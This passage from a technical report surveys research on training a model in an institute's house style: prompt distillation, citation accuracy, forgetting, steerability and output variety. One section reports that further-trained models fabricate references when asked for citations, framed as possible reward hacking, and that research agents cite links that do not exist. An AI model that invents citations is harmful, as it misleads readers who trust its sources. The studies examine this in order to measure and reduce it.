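| Medical, Llama 3.1 8B | 68.4 | 72.2 | 75.2 | 76.7 |
| Medical, Llama 3.2 3B | 59.4 | 66.4 | 71.0 | 76.3 |
| Medical, Qwen2.5 7B | 46.4 | 52.6 | 58.5 | 62.3 |
| Safety, Llama 3.1 8B | 70.7 | 75.3 | 77.2 | 79.6 |
| Safety, Llama 3.2 3B | 30.7 | 69.5 | 83.3 | 83.1 |
| Safety, Qwen2.5 7B | 69.1 | 72.7 | 77.0 | 78.1 |

On-policy training did better in five of the six cases. Surprisingly, every distilled model beat the original model with its prompt. A student that copied its teacher perfectly would only match it, so something besides the prompt's instructions must have helped. To explain similar results in maths and games, Ye and colleagues suggest that the training questions provided an additional learning signal.

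Hao and colleagues' results suggest that distillation can also improve accuracy just by making a model more decisive. Distilling an instruction to answer as quickly as possible raised a model's accuracy in maths competitions by 17.5 points, while distilling correct solutions to the training problems raised it by only 10.6. Accuracy on exam questions is therefore poor evidence of how fully a student has absorbed its prompt, and a compliance rate would be a more direct measure.

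In *When Context Returns*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) repeated the on-policy experiments with the same code but different prompts and longer training, and the advantage over prompting also mostly disappeared. In seven of eight cases, the distilled model without the prompt scored below the original model with it, by at most 2.5 points. The institute should probably expect on-policy distillation to match its prompt at best.

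### Putting the original prompt back

A developer might send the original prompt to a distilled model as a precaution, or because another part of the software still includes it. Wang and colleagues tested the effect on 14 combinations of model and task, covering medical questions, harmful-content classification, two puzzle games and maths. In 8 of the 14, restoring the prompt lowered accuracy and turned many correct answers into wrong ones.

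The harm rate is the share of correct answers that become wrong. Across the eight tests with system prompts, it ranged from 3.7% to 15.7%. The highest rate was for Llama 3.2 3B on medical questions, where the model's score fell from 74.8% without the prompt to 65.3% with it.

These rates may overstate the damage. A prompt can also turn some right answers into wrong ones in an undistilled model, and the paper gives no harm rate for the original models. In the games and maths, the model also sampled its outputs at random, so some results would have changed on a second attempt anyway. The loss of accuracy is better evidence of damage. With the medical prompt, Llama 3.1 8B scored 79.2% before distillation and 75.0% after.

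This happens because the training objective compares the student without the prompt to the teacher with the prompt. It doesn't measure how the student behaves when given the prompt. The student uses the same weights with and without the prompt, so training can also change its behaviour with the prompt in any direction.

Wang and colleagues add a term that ties the two cases together:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L(\theta) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\Big(\overline{p(\cdot \mid x; \theta)}\,\Big\|\,p(\cdot \mid s, x; \theta)\Big)$$

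The student produces both probabilities in the new term, the first without the prompt and the second with it. The bar marks the first as a fixed target, or anchor, so the term changes only how the student behaves with the prompt. The number $\beta$, usually 0.5 in these tests, sets the term's weight. The method reuses answers that the student has already written, so it adds only one more pass through the model per training step.

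The anchor reduced the harm rate in 12 of the 14 cases, and the average change across all 14 was a reduction of 7.2 points. The games produced much of that average; in the eight tests with system prompts, the reduction was about 4.9 points. Llama 3.2 3B's harm rate on medical questions fell from 15.7% to 1.6%, and its accuracy with the prompt rose from 65.3% to 75.3%.

The anchor can hurt performance when the student has learned only part of what the prompt contains. In one game, a distilled model won 86.5% of the time with the prompt and 73.4% without it. Adding the anchor lowered its win rate with the prompt to 70.1%, because the term pulled its behaviour with the prompt towards its weaker behaviour without it. All the results come from single training runs, so small differences may be due to chance.

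The institute's simplest protection is to run the compliance test on the distilled model both with and without the original prompt. If the institute needs the model to comply in both cases, it can use the anchor or, more simply, include some training examples that keep the prompt.

### Tests closer to style

None of these experiments distilled style rules, and answering a medical question wrongly is a different kind of failure from using a forbidden bullet list. So it's unclear whether restoring a house-style prompt would do similar harm.

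The closest test is the role-play study by Xu and colleagues. The teacher received a profile of about 2,000 tokens for each fictional character, including its way of speaking and sample dialogue. The students, copies of Qwen2.5-7B, received a summary of about 100 tokens. During training, the students wrote conversations of up to 40 turns, and the teacher evaluated every reply. The researchers then gave the trained models only the short summaries and measured how consistently they stayed in character, on a scale from 0 to 100.

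| Training method | After 10 turns | After 60 turns |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on dialogues written with the full profile | 82.0 | 60.0 |
| Reinforcement learning over whole conversations | 86.0 | 74.0 |
| On-policy distillation | 88.2 | 83.0 |

These results only partly show whether a trained style lasts longer in conversation than a prompted one. Training alone doesn't prevent drift, since the SFT model lost 22 points. Training a model on its own long conversations seems to help, as exposure bias would predict. But every model in the comparison relied on the short summary, so the study doesn't show how much an untrained model with the full profile in its prompt would have drifted.

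Staying in character also involves much more than style. Before training, replacing the full profile with the summary lowered the model's style rating from 76.2 to 57.9 and its rating for the character's knowledge even more, from 72.4 to 43.9. Models gave these ratings, and the researchers trained each version only once.

*Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment in which the student and teacher differed only in their instructions. One was told to solve problems concisely and the other to solve them in detail. When the student had the concise instruction and the teacher the detailed one, training made the outputs shorter. Swapping the instructions made them longer. Simple copying of the teacher would have had the opposite effect, so the institute shouldn't assume that a 150-word limit will transfer just because the teacher keeps to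 it.

### Producing the adapter without a training run

Each new prompt normally requires a new training run. *Doc-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, 2026) trained a second network that reads a text and outputs a LoRA correction for the main model. Generating a correction took less than a second per text, compared with 40 to more than 100 seconds for ordinary distillation in the same tests. On questions about short passages, a model with the correction scored 82.5% as high as it did when it could read the passage.

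Charakorn and colleagues suggest that this method would suit persistent instructions, but they tested it on facts in documents, not on style. It also requires first training the second network on a very large collection of texts. The speed would be useful to a company that keeps a separate style for each of thousands of customers, but an institute that changes its five rules once or twice a year can wait for an ordinary training run.

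## Getting citations into the right form and onto the right source

The fourth rule of the house style is to cite sources by author and year. An answer that credits a claim about rents to "Okafor (2019)" is in the right form, but if Okafor's publication is about bus routes, the citation is wrong and may mislead a reader more than no citation would. Code can check the form, but checking the source means comparing each claim with the text it cites. The institute therefore needs a second test, and a way of producing citations that does more than imitate their appearance.

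### Citation precision and recall

Citation precision is the share of citations that support the claim they are attached to. Citation recall is the share of claims that their citations, taken together, fully support. A model that cites every publication after every sentence gets high recall and low precision. A model that makes ten claims and cites a source for only one, correctly, has perfect precision and 10% recall.

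Suppose an answer makes four claims and contains five citations (the claims and names are invented):

| Claim | Cited | Supported? |
|---|---|---|
| Rents rose faster in small towns than in cities | Okafor (2019) | Yes |
| The survey covered forty towns | Okafor (2019) and Lindqvist (2021) | By Okafor only |
| New building slowed after 2015 | Lindqvist (2021) | Yes |
| Landlords blamed interest rates | Brandt (2020) | No |

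Three of the five citations support their claims, so precision is 60%. Three of the four claims have full support, so recall is 75%. Researchers often combine the two in an F1 score, their harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{2 \times 0.60 \times 0.75}{0.60 + 0.75} = 0.67$$

All five citations would pass a check of their form.

Benchmarks calculate recall and precision differently, so scores from different benchmarks are not comparable. *Are Finer Citations Always Better?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives half a point of recall for partial support and calculates precision for each claim before averaging, which would make precision 62.5% in this example. Scores also depend on the judge, and the LLM judge in that study gave exactly the same verdict as human annotators 81% of the time.

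Neither measure tests whether a claim is true. If Okafor miscounted the towns, an answer that repeats the mistake and cites Okafor gets full marks.

### How much text to cite

The reader sees the name of a whole publication, but the software needs to cite a smaller unit so that the claim can be checked. Wang and colleagues split long documents into blocks of 1 to 32 sentences and had four models, with 8 to 120 billion weights, cite the blocks by number. They compared only claims that cited similar amounts of text. Blocks of four or eight sentences, about a paragraph, gave the best citation F1 in 12 of 16 comparisons, and single sentences never did. When Llama 3.3 70B cited 8 to 15 sentences for a claim, its F1 was 0.37 with single sentences and 0.67 with blocks of eight.

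This is probably because a sentence often depends on its neighbours. "It rose by a third" can't support a claim without the earlier sentence that identifies what rose. Some of the gain probably also comes from the scoring. A block of eight sentences counts as a correct citation if any part of it is relevant, while eight sentences cited separately must each be relevant. Recall isn't affected, because the judge reads all the cited text together. Numbering paragraphs is a sensible default for the institute.

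### Prompting for citations

The usual method is to search a collection for passages relevant to the question, add them to the prompt with identifiers, and tell the model to cite them. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025) surveys 134 papers on generating text with evidence. Of these, 78% used prompting and 45% used some form of training, with many using both.

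How well prompting works depends on how well the model follows instructions. *SelfCite* (Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists citation F1 scores on LongBench-Cite, a benchmark of questions about long documents, for models given instructions and one worked example. Llama 3.1 8B scored 19.7, the 70B version 40.4 and GPT-4o 65.6. These models date from 2024, and current ones would presumably do better.

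Getting the form right is almost trivial if the model writes only a passage number and the institute's software replaces it with the author and year from the institute's records. The software then also determines how to print a work with three authors, or two works that Okafor published in 2019. Letting the model write the names is riskier. *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (2026) warns that a model connected to a reference database may still corrupt the details as it processes the search results. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026), models tended to give the correct first author and invent the coauthors, an error that no check of the form would catch.

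### Constrained decoding

The formal grammars that can guarantee a layout can also guarantee the form of a citation, a method called constrained decoding. If $A$ is the set of tokens the grammar allows at some point, the software replaces the model's probability $p(v)$ for each token $v$ with

$$p'(v) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{p(v)}{\sum_{u \in A} p(u)} & \text{if } v \in A \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

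Suppose the software has supplied passages by Okafor and Lindqvist, and the model has reached the place for a source. It gives Brandt a probability of 0.7, Okafor 0.2 and Lindqvist 0.1. The grammar rules out Brandt, which wasn't supplied, and the other two rise to 0.67 and 0.33. The model can now cite only a supplied work, but it will probably cite the wrong one, because the high probability for Brandt suggests that the claim didn't come from either passage. The grammar should therefore let the model leave a claim uncited, so that it isn't forced to attach a real publication to an unsupported statement.

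### Adding citations afterwards

In a third method, the model writes the answer without citations, and a second step searches for a passage that supports each claim. But the search returns the closest match it can find, even if that passage doesn't support the claim.

Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, compared four methods that cite while writing with four that add citations afterwards, nearly all using Llama 3.1 8B. Human raters found every claim properly supported in 78% of answers with citations added afterwards and 69% of answers with citations added during writing. They found citations to sources that were invented or outside the reference collection in 37% of the first group and 41% of the second. The methods in each group also differed in other ways, so timing may not be the cause. Retrieval mattered more than timing. On FEVER, a collection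 of claims to verify, giving the model retrieved text raised the citation score of the cite-while-writing approach from 27% to 77%.

The house style makes this method harder to use by putting the source's name in the sentence. Software can append a bracketed reference to a finished sentence, but to produce "Okafor (2019) found that rents rose", the model has to rewrite the sentence and may change the claim.

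### The FullCite comparison

*Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues, 2026) tests all three methods on the same questions. Its citation format, FullCite, puts a document identifier and an exact quotation after each claim. The first method relies on the prompt alone. The second uses a grammar that permits only real identifiers and, inside a quotation, only words from the document. The third lets the model write freely, then replaces each inexact quotation with the most similar passage in the document the model named. For comparison, the paper also tests searching for evidence after a model has written the whole answer.

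The table gives two F1 scores for each method, the first for citing the right documents and the second for finding the right passage within them. Qwen3-8B wrote the answers in the first three rows, and Gemma 3 12B wrote those in the last.

| Method | ASQA (general) | BioASQ (biomedical) | ExpertQA (32 fields) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 33.9 / 12.8 | 58.1 / 6.2 | 56.4 / 5.6 |
| Constrained decoding | 74.6 / 55.1 | 43.4 / 17.4 | 65.8 / 27.2 |
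| Quotations repaired afterwards | 81.0 / 61.9 | 49.3 / 24.2 | 53.9 / 28.4 |
| Evidence found afterwards | 93.7 / 75.1 | 47.4 / 16.8 | 82.5 / 32.7 |

No method was best in every case, but all of them were better at naming the document than at finding the passage. For Qwen3-8B, both ways of enforcing the quotation greatly improved the passage score, but on BioASQ they lowered the document score. With Gemma, prompting alone found the right BioASQ passages more often (28.8) than either enforced version (about 21).

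The ASQA scores are weaker evidence than they appear. Questions came with fewer than two documents on average, which left little chance of citing the wrong one, so a low document score mostly reflects missing citations. The enforced versions also ran out of retries about 40% of the time and returned a refusal. The scores probably exclude these refusals, because a document score of 81 would be impossible if 40% of the answers scored zero.

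The models also cited earlier documents more often. In BioASQ, where each question came with five documents, 81.8% of citations went to the first two. The institute's software should put the most relevant passages first, and the editors should include test questions whose answer is in the last passage.

### Training with the model's own probabilities

Training a model to cite sources normally requires examples in which someone has marked the right source for every claim. SelfCite, a method from Chuang and colleagues, instead gets a training signal from the model itself. If a claim depends on the cited sentences, removing them from the context should make the model much less likely to generate the claim, and keeping only them should leave that likelihood about the same.

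Let $r$ be the claim, $C$ all the supplied text, $E$ the cited sentences, and $C \setminus E$ the text without them. The reward adds the drop in log-probability after removal to the change when only the cited sentences remain:

$$\big[\ln p(r \mid C) - \ln p(r \mid C \setminus E)\big] + \big[\ln p(r \mid E) - \ln p(r \mid C)\big] = \ln p(r \mid E) - \ln p(r \mid C \setminus E)$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the log-probability of "The survey covered forty towns" is −10 given all the text, −25 without the cited sentence, and −12 given only that sentence. The reward is −12 + 25 = 13. If the citation pointed to an irrelevant sentence, removing that sentence would leave the log-probability at −10, while keeping only that sentence might lower it to −27, for a reward of −27 + 10 = −17.

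Chuang and colleagues sampled ten candidate citations for each claim and used the reward to pick the best one. They also used the reward to train the model with SimPO, a relative of DPO, on pairs of answers with identical claims. The preferred answer had the improved citations, and the rejected answer had the originals. The improved citations tended to be longer, which could have taught the model simply to cite more text, so the researchers padded the rejected ones with nearby sentences.

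| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Citation F1 on LongBench-Cite |
|---|---|
| Prompted with one example | 19.7 |
| SFT on annotated answers | 73.8 |
| SFT, then best of ten citations | 77.5 |
| SFT, then preference training | 77.9 |
| SFT, then both | 79.1 |

Ordinary SFT produced most of the improvement. It used LongCite-45K, a training set from the same researchers who built the benchmark, so the model had been trained on almost exactly the task in the test. The reward added four or five points. It can also help a developer who has no annotated answers. With labels derived from the model's own behaviour in place of the annotated data, SFT reached 65.7, and adding both uses of the reward raised the score to 71.5.

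The reward measures whether the model relied on a passage, which is slightly different from whether the passage supports the claim. If the model already knows a fact from its original training, removing the cited sentence may hardly change the probability of the claim, so a good citation earns little reward. This is less likely for obscure facts, such as the results of an institute's little-known survey, than for widely known ones, such as the capital of France.

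### Training on a few hundred citations

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Concise and Sufficient Sub-Sentence Citations for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, trained models with the aim of highlighting only the words a reader needs, which is closer to what a house style requires. For example, to cite the year in which the Great Barrier Reef became a UNESCO site, a model should highlight the clause with the date and an earlier clause that names the reef, without the rest of either sentence.

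The paper describes training with LoRA on 500 hand-annotated examples and 1,000 generated by language models and filtered by a separately trained model. The table shows how much the words each model cited overlapped with those human annotators chose.

| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.46 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.40 | 0.65 |

It's unclear how many examples this took. In the paper's test of data size, Qwen gets the same score, 0.7319, with the 500 hand-annotated examples alone, and 0.7653 with 1,000. Either way, Qwen learned most of the standard from a few hundred careful examples. The study has no separate baseline with a carefully written prompt, so it doesn't show that training was necessary. A version of Llama trained on LongCite's whole-sentence citations scored 0.53, unsurprisingly, because this test penalises citing whole sentences.

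### When training does worse than a prompt

In *C2-Cite*, Yu, Bai and colleagues (2026) compared prompted and fine-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B on three sets of questions. The table averages the results and includes a score for whether the answers were correct.

| Method | Citation F1 | Answer correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt with five passages | 35.3 | 22.1 |
| Prompt with short extracts from the passages | 48.5 | 11.6 |
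| SFT on SynSciQA++, a synthetic data set | 32.8 | 22.1 |
| Front, with preference training | 50.3 | 20.7 |
| C²-Cite, also trained on SynSciQA++ | 53.2 | 24.3 |

After supervised fine-tuning on SynSciQA++, the model was slightly worse at citing than it was with a plain prompt. With the least filtered version of that training data, citation F1 fell to 19.7. The contrast with the large gain in the SelfCite experiments suggests that how well the training data matches the task matters more than whether the model is fine-tuned.

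C²-Cite did much better with the same data by changing how the model represents a citation. To an ordinary model, a marker such as a bracketed number means almost nothing by itself. C²-Cite represents each document's marker as the average of the vectors for the document's tokens, so the marker carries some of the document's content. As the model writes, a small classifier decides whether the next token should be a citation. If so, the model compares its current internal state with each document's average and cites the closest match. Replacing these averages with ordinary markers cut citation F1 by about a quarter. The method requires changes to the model's input and output layers, so a developer who rents a commercial model can't use it.

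### Better citations and better answers

The same table shows that better citations don't always come with better answers. Giving the model short extracts instead of full passages raised its citation F1 from 35.3 to 48.5 but halved its correctness, probably because the extracts left out information the answers needed. Front's citations were far better than the plain prompt's, but its answers were slightly worse. Yu and colleagues also found that answers were less correct after training on SynSciQA++ with its citations than after training on the same data without citations. They suggest that citation markers disrupt the text patterns a model originally learned. C²-Cite's higher correctness fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

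Wang and colleagues raised attribution scores by 18% to 59% by choosing the best block size for each model, while correctness changed by between −2.3% and +4.4%. A model's citations can evidently improve with little change in the correctness of its answers.

FullCite seems to show the opposite. On BioASQ's yes-or-no questions, the score for correct answers rose from 38.6 without citations to 81.8 with a prompt that asked for them. But Yeginbergen and colleagues report that the prompted models often left citations out on these questions, so the citations can't explain much of the gain, and something else in the prompt may have caused it. Enforcing the citations lowered the score to 69.5 with repaired quotations and 63.9 with constrained decoding. The institute should therefore score correctness separately and never treat a rise in citation F1 as a sign that the answers have improved.

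### References that do not exist

A model that has learned that answers contain citations may supply one even when it has no source. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, tested this with 900 questions on law, science and medicine and no documents to draw on. The study compared base models, which were only pretrained on text, with versions of the same models after SFT and later stages of training. In the further-trained models, asking for at least two citations raised the share of answers with a fabricated citation from 34% to 74%. Asking for a long answer without mentioning sources raised it to 45%, so length explains only part of the rise.

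The size of the effect depends on the scoring. Naboulsi's preregistered procedure accepted some citations as real without a second check. Under that procedure, the rate with the request for citations was 57%, and the effect was in the same direction.

Most of the increase over the base models had already appeared after SFT. But base models rarely cite anything, even when asked. One of them produced a citation in only 5% of its answers, compared with 76% after full training. SFT therefore partly taught the models to comply with the request, which gave them more chances to fabricate citations. Naboulsi concludes that training may reward fabrication but that his experiment doesn't prove it.

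None of these models had special training in a citation format, and no experiment here compares what a model invents before and after such training. The nearest evidence concerns questions that the supplied documents can't answer. In *CAGE*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) scored small models on both citing sources and refusing to answer. On ASQA, training with the Front method raised the citation score of Qwen2.5-0.5B from 0.3 to 45.9 but lowered its refusal score from 47.2 to 39.2. For the 1.5B model, the drop in refusal score was negligible. Their own method, CAGE, reached 70.5 for citations and 69.9 for refusals with the smaller model. Its training data includes questions with insufficient documents, paired with an explanation of what is missing.

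An institute that trains a model on its archive of answers should expect a similar problem, because editors presumably answered only the letters they had sources for. If every training example contains a citation, the model has no examples of answering without one. The editors should add questions that no publication covers and state that in the answers.

The system prompt also needs to tell the model what to do when it has no source, for example "If no passage supports a claim, leave the claim out." Without such an instruction, the citation rule can become a demand for a citation in every answer. In Naboulsi's experiment, 67% of answers contained citations when the prompt asked for them, compared with 32% when the prompt said uncertainty was better than a wrong citation.

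Newer models still fabricate references when they cite from memory. In the biomedical study, the fabrication rate ranged from 10.2% to 98.4% across 26 models. Among the five released in 2026, the rate was 35.3%, and only 31.8% of their responses were correct in every detail.

### How research products handle citations

Commercial research tools reduce the risk by searching the web before they answer, but they don't eliminate it. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, checked links from ten products from 2024 and 2025. Between 5% and 18% of the links didn't work, and between 3% and 13% also had no copy in the Wayback Machine, a web archive, so they probably never existed. Gemini 2.5 Pro's "deep research" mode, which runs many searches and writes a long report, had the highest rate of such links,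 at 13.3%. OpenAI's equivalent had 3.5%. Rao and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's tool may cite only pages it has visited, but they couldn't confirm this from outside.

They then gave three models a tool that tests each link and looks for an archived copy. Confirmed dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tool couldn't classify another 10% to 20% of links, mostly because websites block automated visits. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, called the tool but kept proposing links that the tool had already flagged.

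Some research agents prevent the problem by keeping their own list of sources. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) examines reports from a system in which several models divide the work, and the model that writes the report receives a numbered list of every web address the others have verified. The institute can do this more easily than a web search tool, because it has a complete list of its own publications. Its software can reject any citation that isn't on the list, or wasn't among the passages supplied for that question. The editors and their LLM judge then only have to check whether the cited passage supports the claim.

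## Testing what else the training changed

A fine-tuned model can follow every rule of the house style and still be worse than the original at something the compliance test doesn't cover. The editors therefore need a second set of tests, which they should run on both models so that they don't blame the training for weaknesses the original already had.

Prompts can also have side effects. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) describes a user who asked for a text-search pattern and banned commas from the reply. The model complied at first, but when the prompt cast it as an analyst, it added explanations that contained commas. A developer can undo this side effect by editing the prompt, whereas undoing one caused by fine-tuning requires removing the LoRA correction or training again.

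### Obeying other instructions

The tuned model must still follow instructions unrelated to the house style, such as a reader's request for French or the editors' instruction to leave out unsupported claims. Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026) found in *InstructReplay* that this ability can collapse. They fine-tuned three small chat models on 9,600 questions and answers from biomedical articles or from technical documents on energy and engineering. The training answers averaged about 30 tokens, while the models' own answers to general instructions averaged about 340.

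Across the six combinations of model and subject, accuracy on IFEval's checkable rules fell by an average of 45 points, and the smallest drop was 33. The median reply shrank from 190 words to 20. One model, asked for an all-lowercase letter urging a friend to vote, wrote a single sentence that began with a capital P.

Short replies were only part of the problem, since accuracy fell by 11 points on rules about length but by at least 55 on rules about structure or specific content, such as a required opening. Shi and colleagues wanted to teach the models facts, but the models also learned from the examples to give terse answers to every request. The institute's answers of up to 150 words are much closer to a chat model's normal length, so its accuracy losses should be smaller, especially if some of its examples contain special requests.

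Formatting the examples wrongly can do similar damage. *The Future of Facts* (2026) reports that training without a chat template and its role markers made the models much worse at following instructions.

The model may also lose steerability, the ability to write differently when asked. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tested this with cultural values instead of styles. They trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 to always choose the same side in everyday dilemmas, for example the individualist option over the collectivist one. They then told the models which side to answer from, and counted a question as steerable only if a model could answer from either side when told to.

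The models were highly steerable before training. As SFT went on, they increasingly chose the trained side regardless of which side the prompt requested, and the final Llama model's steerability was near zero. Training with DPO or reinforcement learning also reduced steerability. When the models answered in their own words, steerability declined later in training, and some models that no longer picked the opposing option could still argue for it.

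The final Llama model could no longer tell which answer matched the requested side. After a few training updates on questions that asked only which answer matched, recognition and steerability both rose above 90% on new questions, and the model largely kept its trained default. The two kinds of prompt had similar wording, which may explain some of the recovery.

The general training that turns a pretrained model into a chatbot can also reduce steerability. *Spectrum Tuning* (2025) compared pretrained models with their chat versions on tasks that required them to adapt to information in the prompt. The chat versions did significantly worse in 35 of 76 comparisons and significantly better in 7.

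Training on more varied data can instead make a model more flexible. In *PersonaFactory*, models fine-tuned on conversations in many styles adapted to the user's formality and emoji use far more than Llama 3.1 8B Instruct did. The institute wouldn't want its model to copy readers' emoji use, but the result suggests that training reduces flexibility mainly when all the examples have the same style.

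None of these experiments trained a house style and then asked for a different one. The editors can test this with a few dozen questions. They should ask the tuned model for a French answer, a 300-word answer and a numbered list, putting each request first in the user's message and then in the system prompt. The system prompt results will show whether the institute could reuse the model for a newsletter with other rules.

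### Sensitivity to wording

Two prompts that mean the same thing can produce different results. Choi (2026), in *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, measured whether fine-tuning makes this better or worse. If a model with weights $\theta$ scores $M_k$ with the $k$th of $K$ wordings of an instruction, and $\bar{M}$ is its average score, its instruction sensitivity is the standard deviation

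$$S(\theta) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(M_k - \bar{M}\right)^2}$$

A model that scores the same with every wording has a sensitivity of zero.

The task was to judge whether a passage answers a search query. Choi used the models' judgements to rank passages and scored each ranking from 0 to 1. He fine-tuned each model with LoRA on 10,000 examples that all used the same instruction, then tested it with ten paraphrases that were not in the training data. The table shows the sensitivity of three sizes of Qwen3. Unlike the short instruction, the detailed one defined relevance.

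| Model | Before training | Trained with the short instruction | Trained with the detailed instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.0905 | 0.0265 | 0.0299 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0332 | 0.0143 | 0.0152 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0126 | 0.0086 | 0.0189 |

Training cut sensitivity to wording by 54% to 71% in the two smaller models. Before training, the smallest model's score ranged from 0.20 to 0.48 depending on the wording, so it had plenty of room to improve. The 8B model was already fairly stable, and neither of its changes was statistically distinguishable from zero.

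However, the difference between the two training instructions at 8B was reliable and appeared in all three training runs. With the shortest paraphrase, the model trained on the detailed instruction scored 0.690, slightly below its score of 0.702 before training. The model may have come to depend on a definition that the short paraphrase lacks. Gemma 2 9B showed a weaker difference in the same direction, and Mistral 7B showed none.

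The scoring method also affected the result. In a second task, on shopping searches, the 8B model seemed to become more sensitive after training when Choi scored the labels it wrote out. The increase didn't appear when Choi compared the probabilities of the two possible labels instead, even though more than 99% of the written labels were in the right format.

Choosing between two labels is very different from writing in a house style, so the 54% to 71% shouldn't be used to predict results for style. The same measure can easily be applied to style, though. If the institute keeps a short system prompt after training, the editors can write five versions of it and measure the compliance rate with each. Rates of 90%, 92%, 94%, 96% and 98% have a standard deviation of 3.2 points. With a fresh set of 200 questions for each version, chance alone would produce about 1.7 points, so a value near 1.7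 is not evidence that wording matters. Using the same questions for every version reduces the noise.

### Variety

Fine-tuning tends to make a model's answers to the same prompt more alike. Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trained six models of 8 to 14 billion weights on the Alpaca collection. They measured variety with Self-BLEU, which scores from 0 to 100 how much a model's different answers to one prompt overlap in words and phrases. For Llama 3.1 8B, the overlap on a set of short writing tasks rose from 12.2 to 44.5, while an LLM judge's quality rating rose from 3.5 to 4.2 out of 5.

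Overlap increased in 11 of 12 comparisons. The exception was Qwen3-8B on short stories, where its answers overlapped more than any other model's before training. Three of the six models had only been pretrained, so an institute that starts from a chat model may have less variety to lose.

An institute that trains a house style wants its answers to be more alike, and few readers ask the same question twice, so the loss of variety matters mainly in two cases. First, readers will notice if every answer starts with "According to". Second, the software's main protection against em dashes is to generate a new answer when the first contains one, and this works best if the new answer differs from the first.

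Klypa and Cherednichenko's maths results support the second concern. On one set of problems, a 7B model trained in the standard way solved 30.9% of them at least once over repeated attempts. A version trained to preserve variety solved 38.6%, even though its average success rate per attempt was slightly lower (14.7% against 15.1%).

They attribute the loss of variety partly to standard training's neglect of rare patterns in the data. One remedy they tested, focal loss, reduces the weight of tokens the model already predicts well. If the model gives the wanted token a probability $p$, the loss is

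$$-(1-p)^{\gamma}\,\ln p$$

instead of $-\ln p$, where the developer chooses $\gamma$. Focal loss cut Llama's overlap on the writing tasks from 44.5 to 28.3, and the researchers' own method, which builds on it, cut it to 20.9. Quality hardly changed.

This remedy could backfire for the institute's em-dash rule. With $\gamma = 2$, a token the model already predicts with probability 0.9 contributes only a hundredth of its ordinary loss. Training would do little to raise a comma's probability from 0.9 to 0.995, roughly the level needed to keep dashes out of 95% of answers. The editors can more easily vary the openings of their training answers and then check how many of the tuned model's answers begin with the same few words.

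### Knowledge and skill

How much a model forgets during fine-tuning depends partly on the method. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman and colleagues, 2024) found that LoRA reduces forgetting compared with full fine-tuning, but teaches the model less. Shi and colleagues saw the same trade-off. Full fine-tuning raised the share of new questions answered correctly by 15.2 points and lowered the average score on five general tests by 28.1 points. With LoRA, the gain was 5.1 points and the loss was 13.7.

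The measured loss depends heavily on the type of test. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that Shi and colleagues scored from the probabilities of the answer options, the fully fine-tuned models lost only 0.4 points on average. When the models had to write out their answers, they lost 28 points in mathematics, 31 in programming and 36 on a set of reasoning puzzles. On the puzzles, the scoring program could not extract an answer from 45% of replies, up from 6%. The models had evidently kept much of their knowledge but had stopped writing answers in the form the tests require, or had stopped working through the steps.

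An institute that checks its tuned model only on a multiple-choice exam could therefore miss most of the damage. It should have the model write complete answers, including some that require calculating a result or comparing two publications.

Shi and colleagues prevented most of the loss with a method they call replay. Before training, the original model, with weights $\theta_0$, writes an answer $z$ to each of 9,600 general instructions $r$. During training, these answers alternate with the new material in equal numbers, and the total loss is

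$$L = L_{\text{new}} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{r,z}\left[\frac{1}{|z|}\sum_{t=1}^{|z|}\mathrm{KL}\Big(p(\cdot \mid r, z_{<t};\theta_0)\,\Big\|\,p(\cdot \mid r, z_{<t};\theta)\Big)\right]$$

The second term penalises the model for moving away from its original probabilities on its own old answers. With $\lambda = 0.25$, the average loss on the general tests fell from 28.1 to 2.4 points, and the models learned as many new facts as before.

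Ordinary SFT on the saved answers worked nearly as well, with a loss of 3.1 points. The source of the answers mattered more. Replacing the model's own answers with those supplied with the instruction collection increased the loss to 7.5 points.

Replaying the model's old answers would preserve its default style too, including the dashes and bullet lists that the institute wants to remove. The institute could filter the old answers with its rule checkers, or it could attach a style cue to its own examples and leave the replayed ones without it. Nobody appears to have tested either option.

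### Accuracy

A model can learn to sound like an expert without learning what the expert knows. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues demonstrated this in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), when many developers were training open models on ChatGPT's answers and reporting that they had nearly caught up. The researchers fine-tuned models of 1.5 to 13 billion weights on large collections of ChatGPT conversations, then had about 70 crowd workers compare the models' answers with ChatGPT's. The workers rated about 70% of the models' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

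On tests of knowledge, programming and problem solving, however, the imitation models never did better than before the training, and sometimes did worse. More imitation data didn't help, but a larger base model did. When asked how one machine-learning algorithm improves on another, the best imitation model wrote an overview, a list of differences and a summary, just as ChatGPT had, but its explanation was completely wrong.

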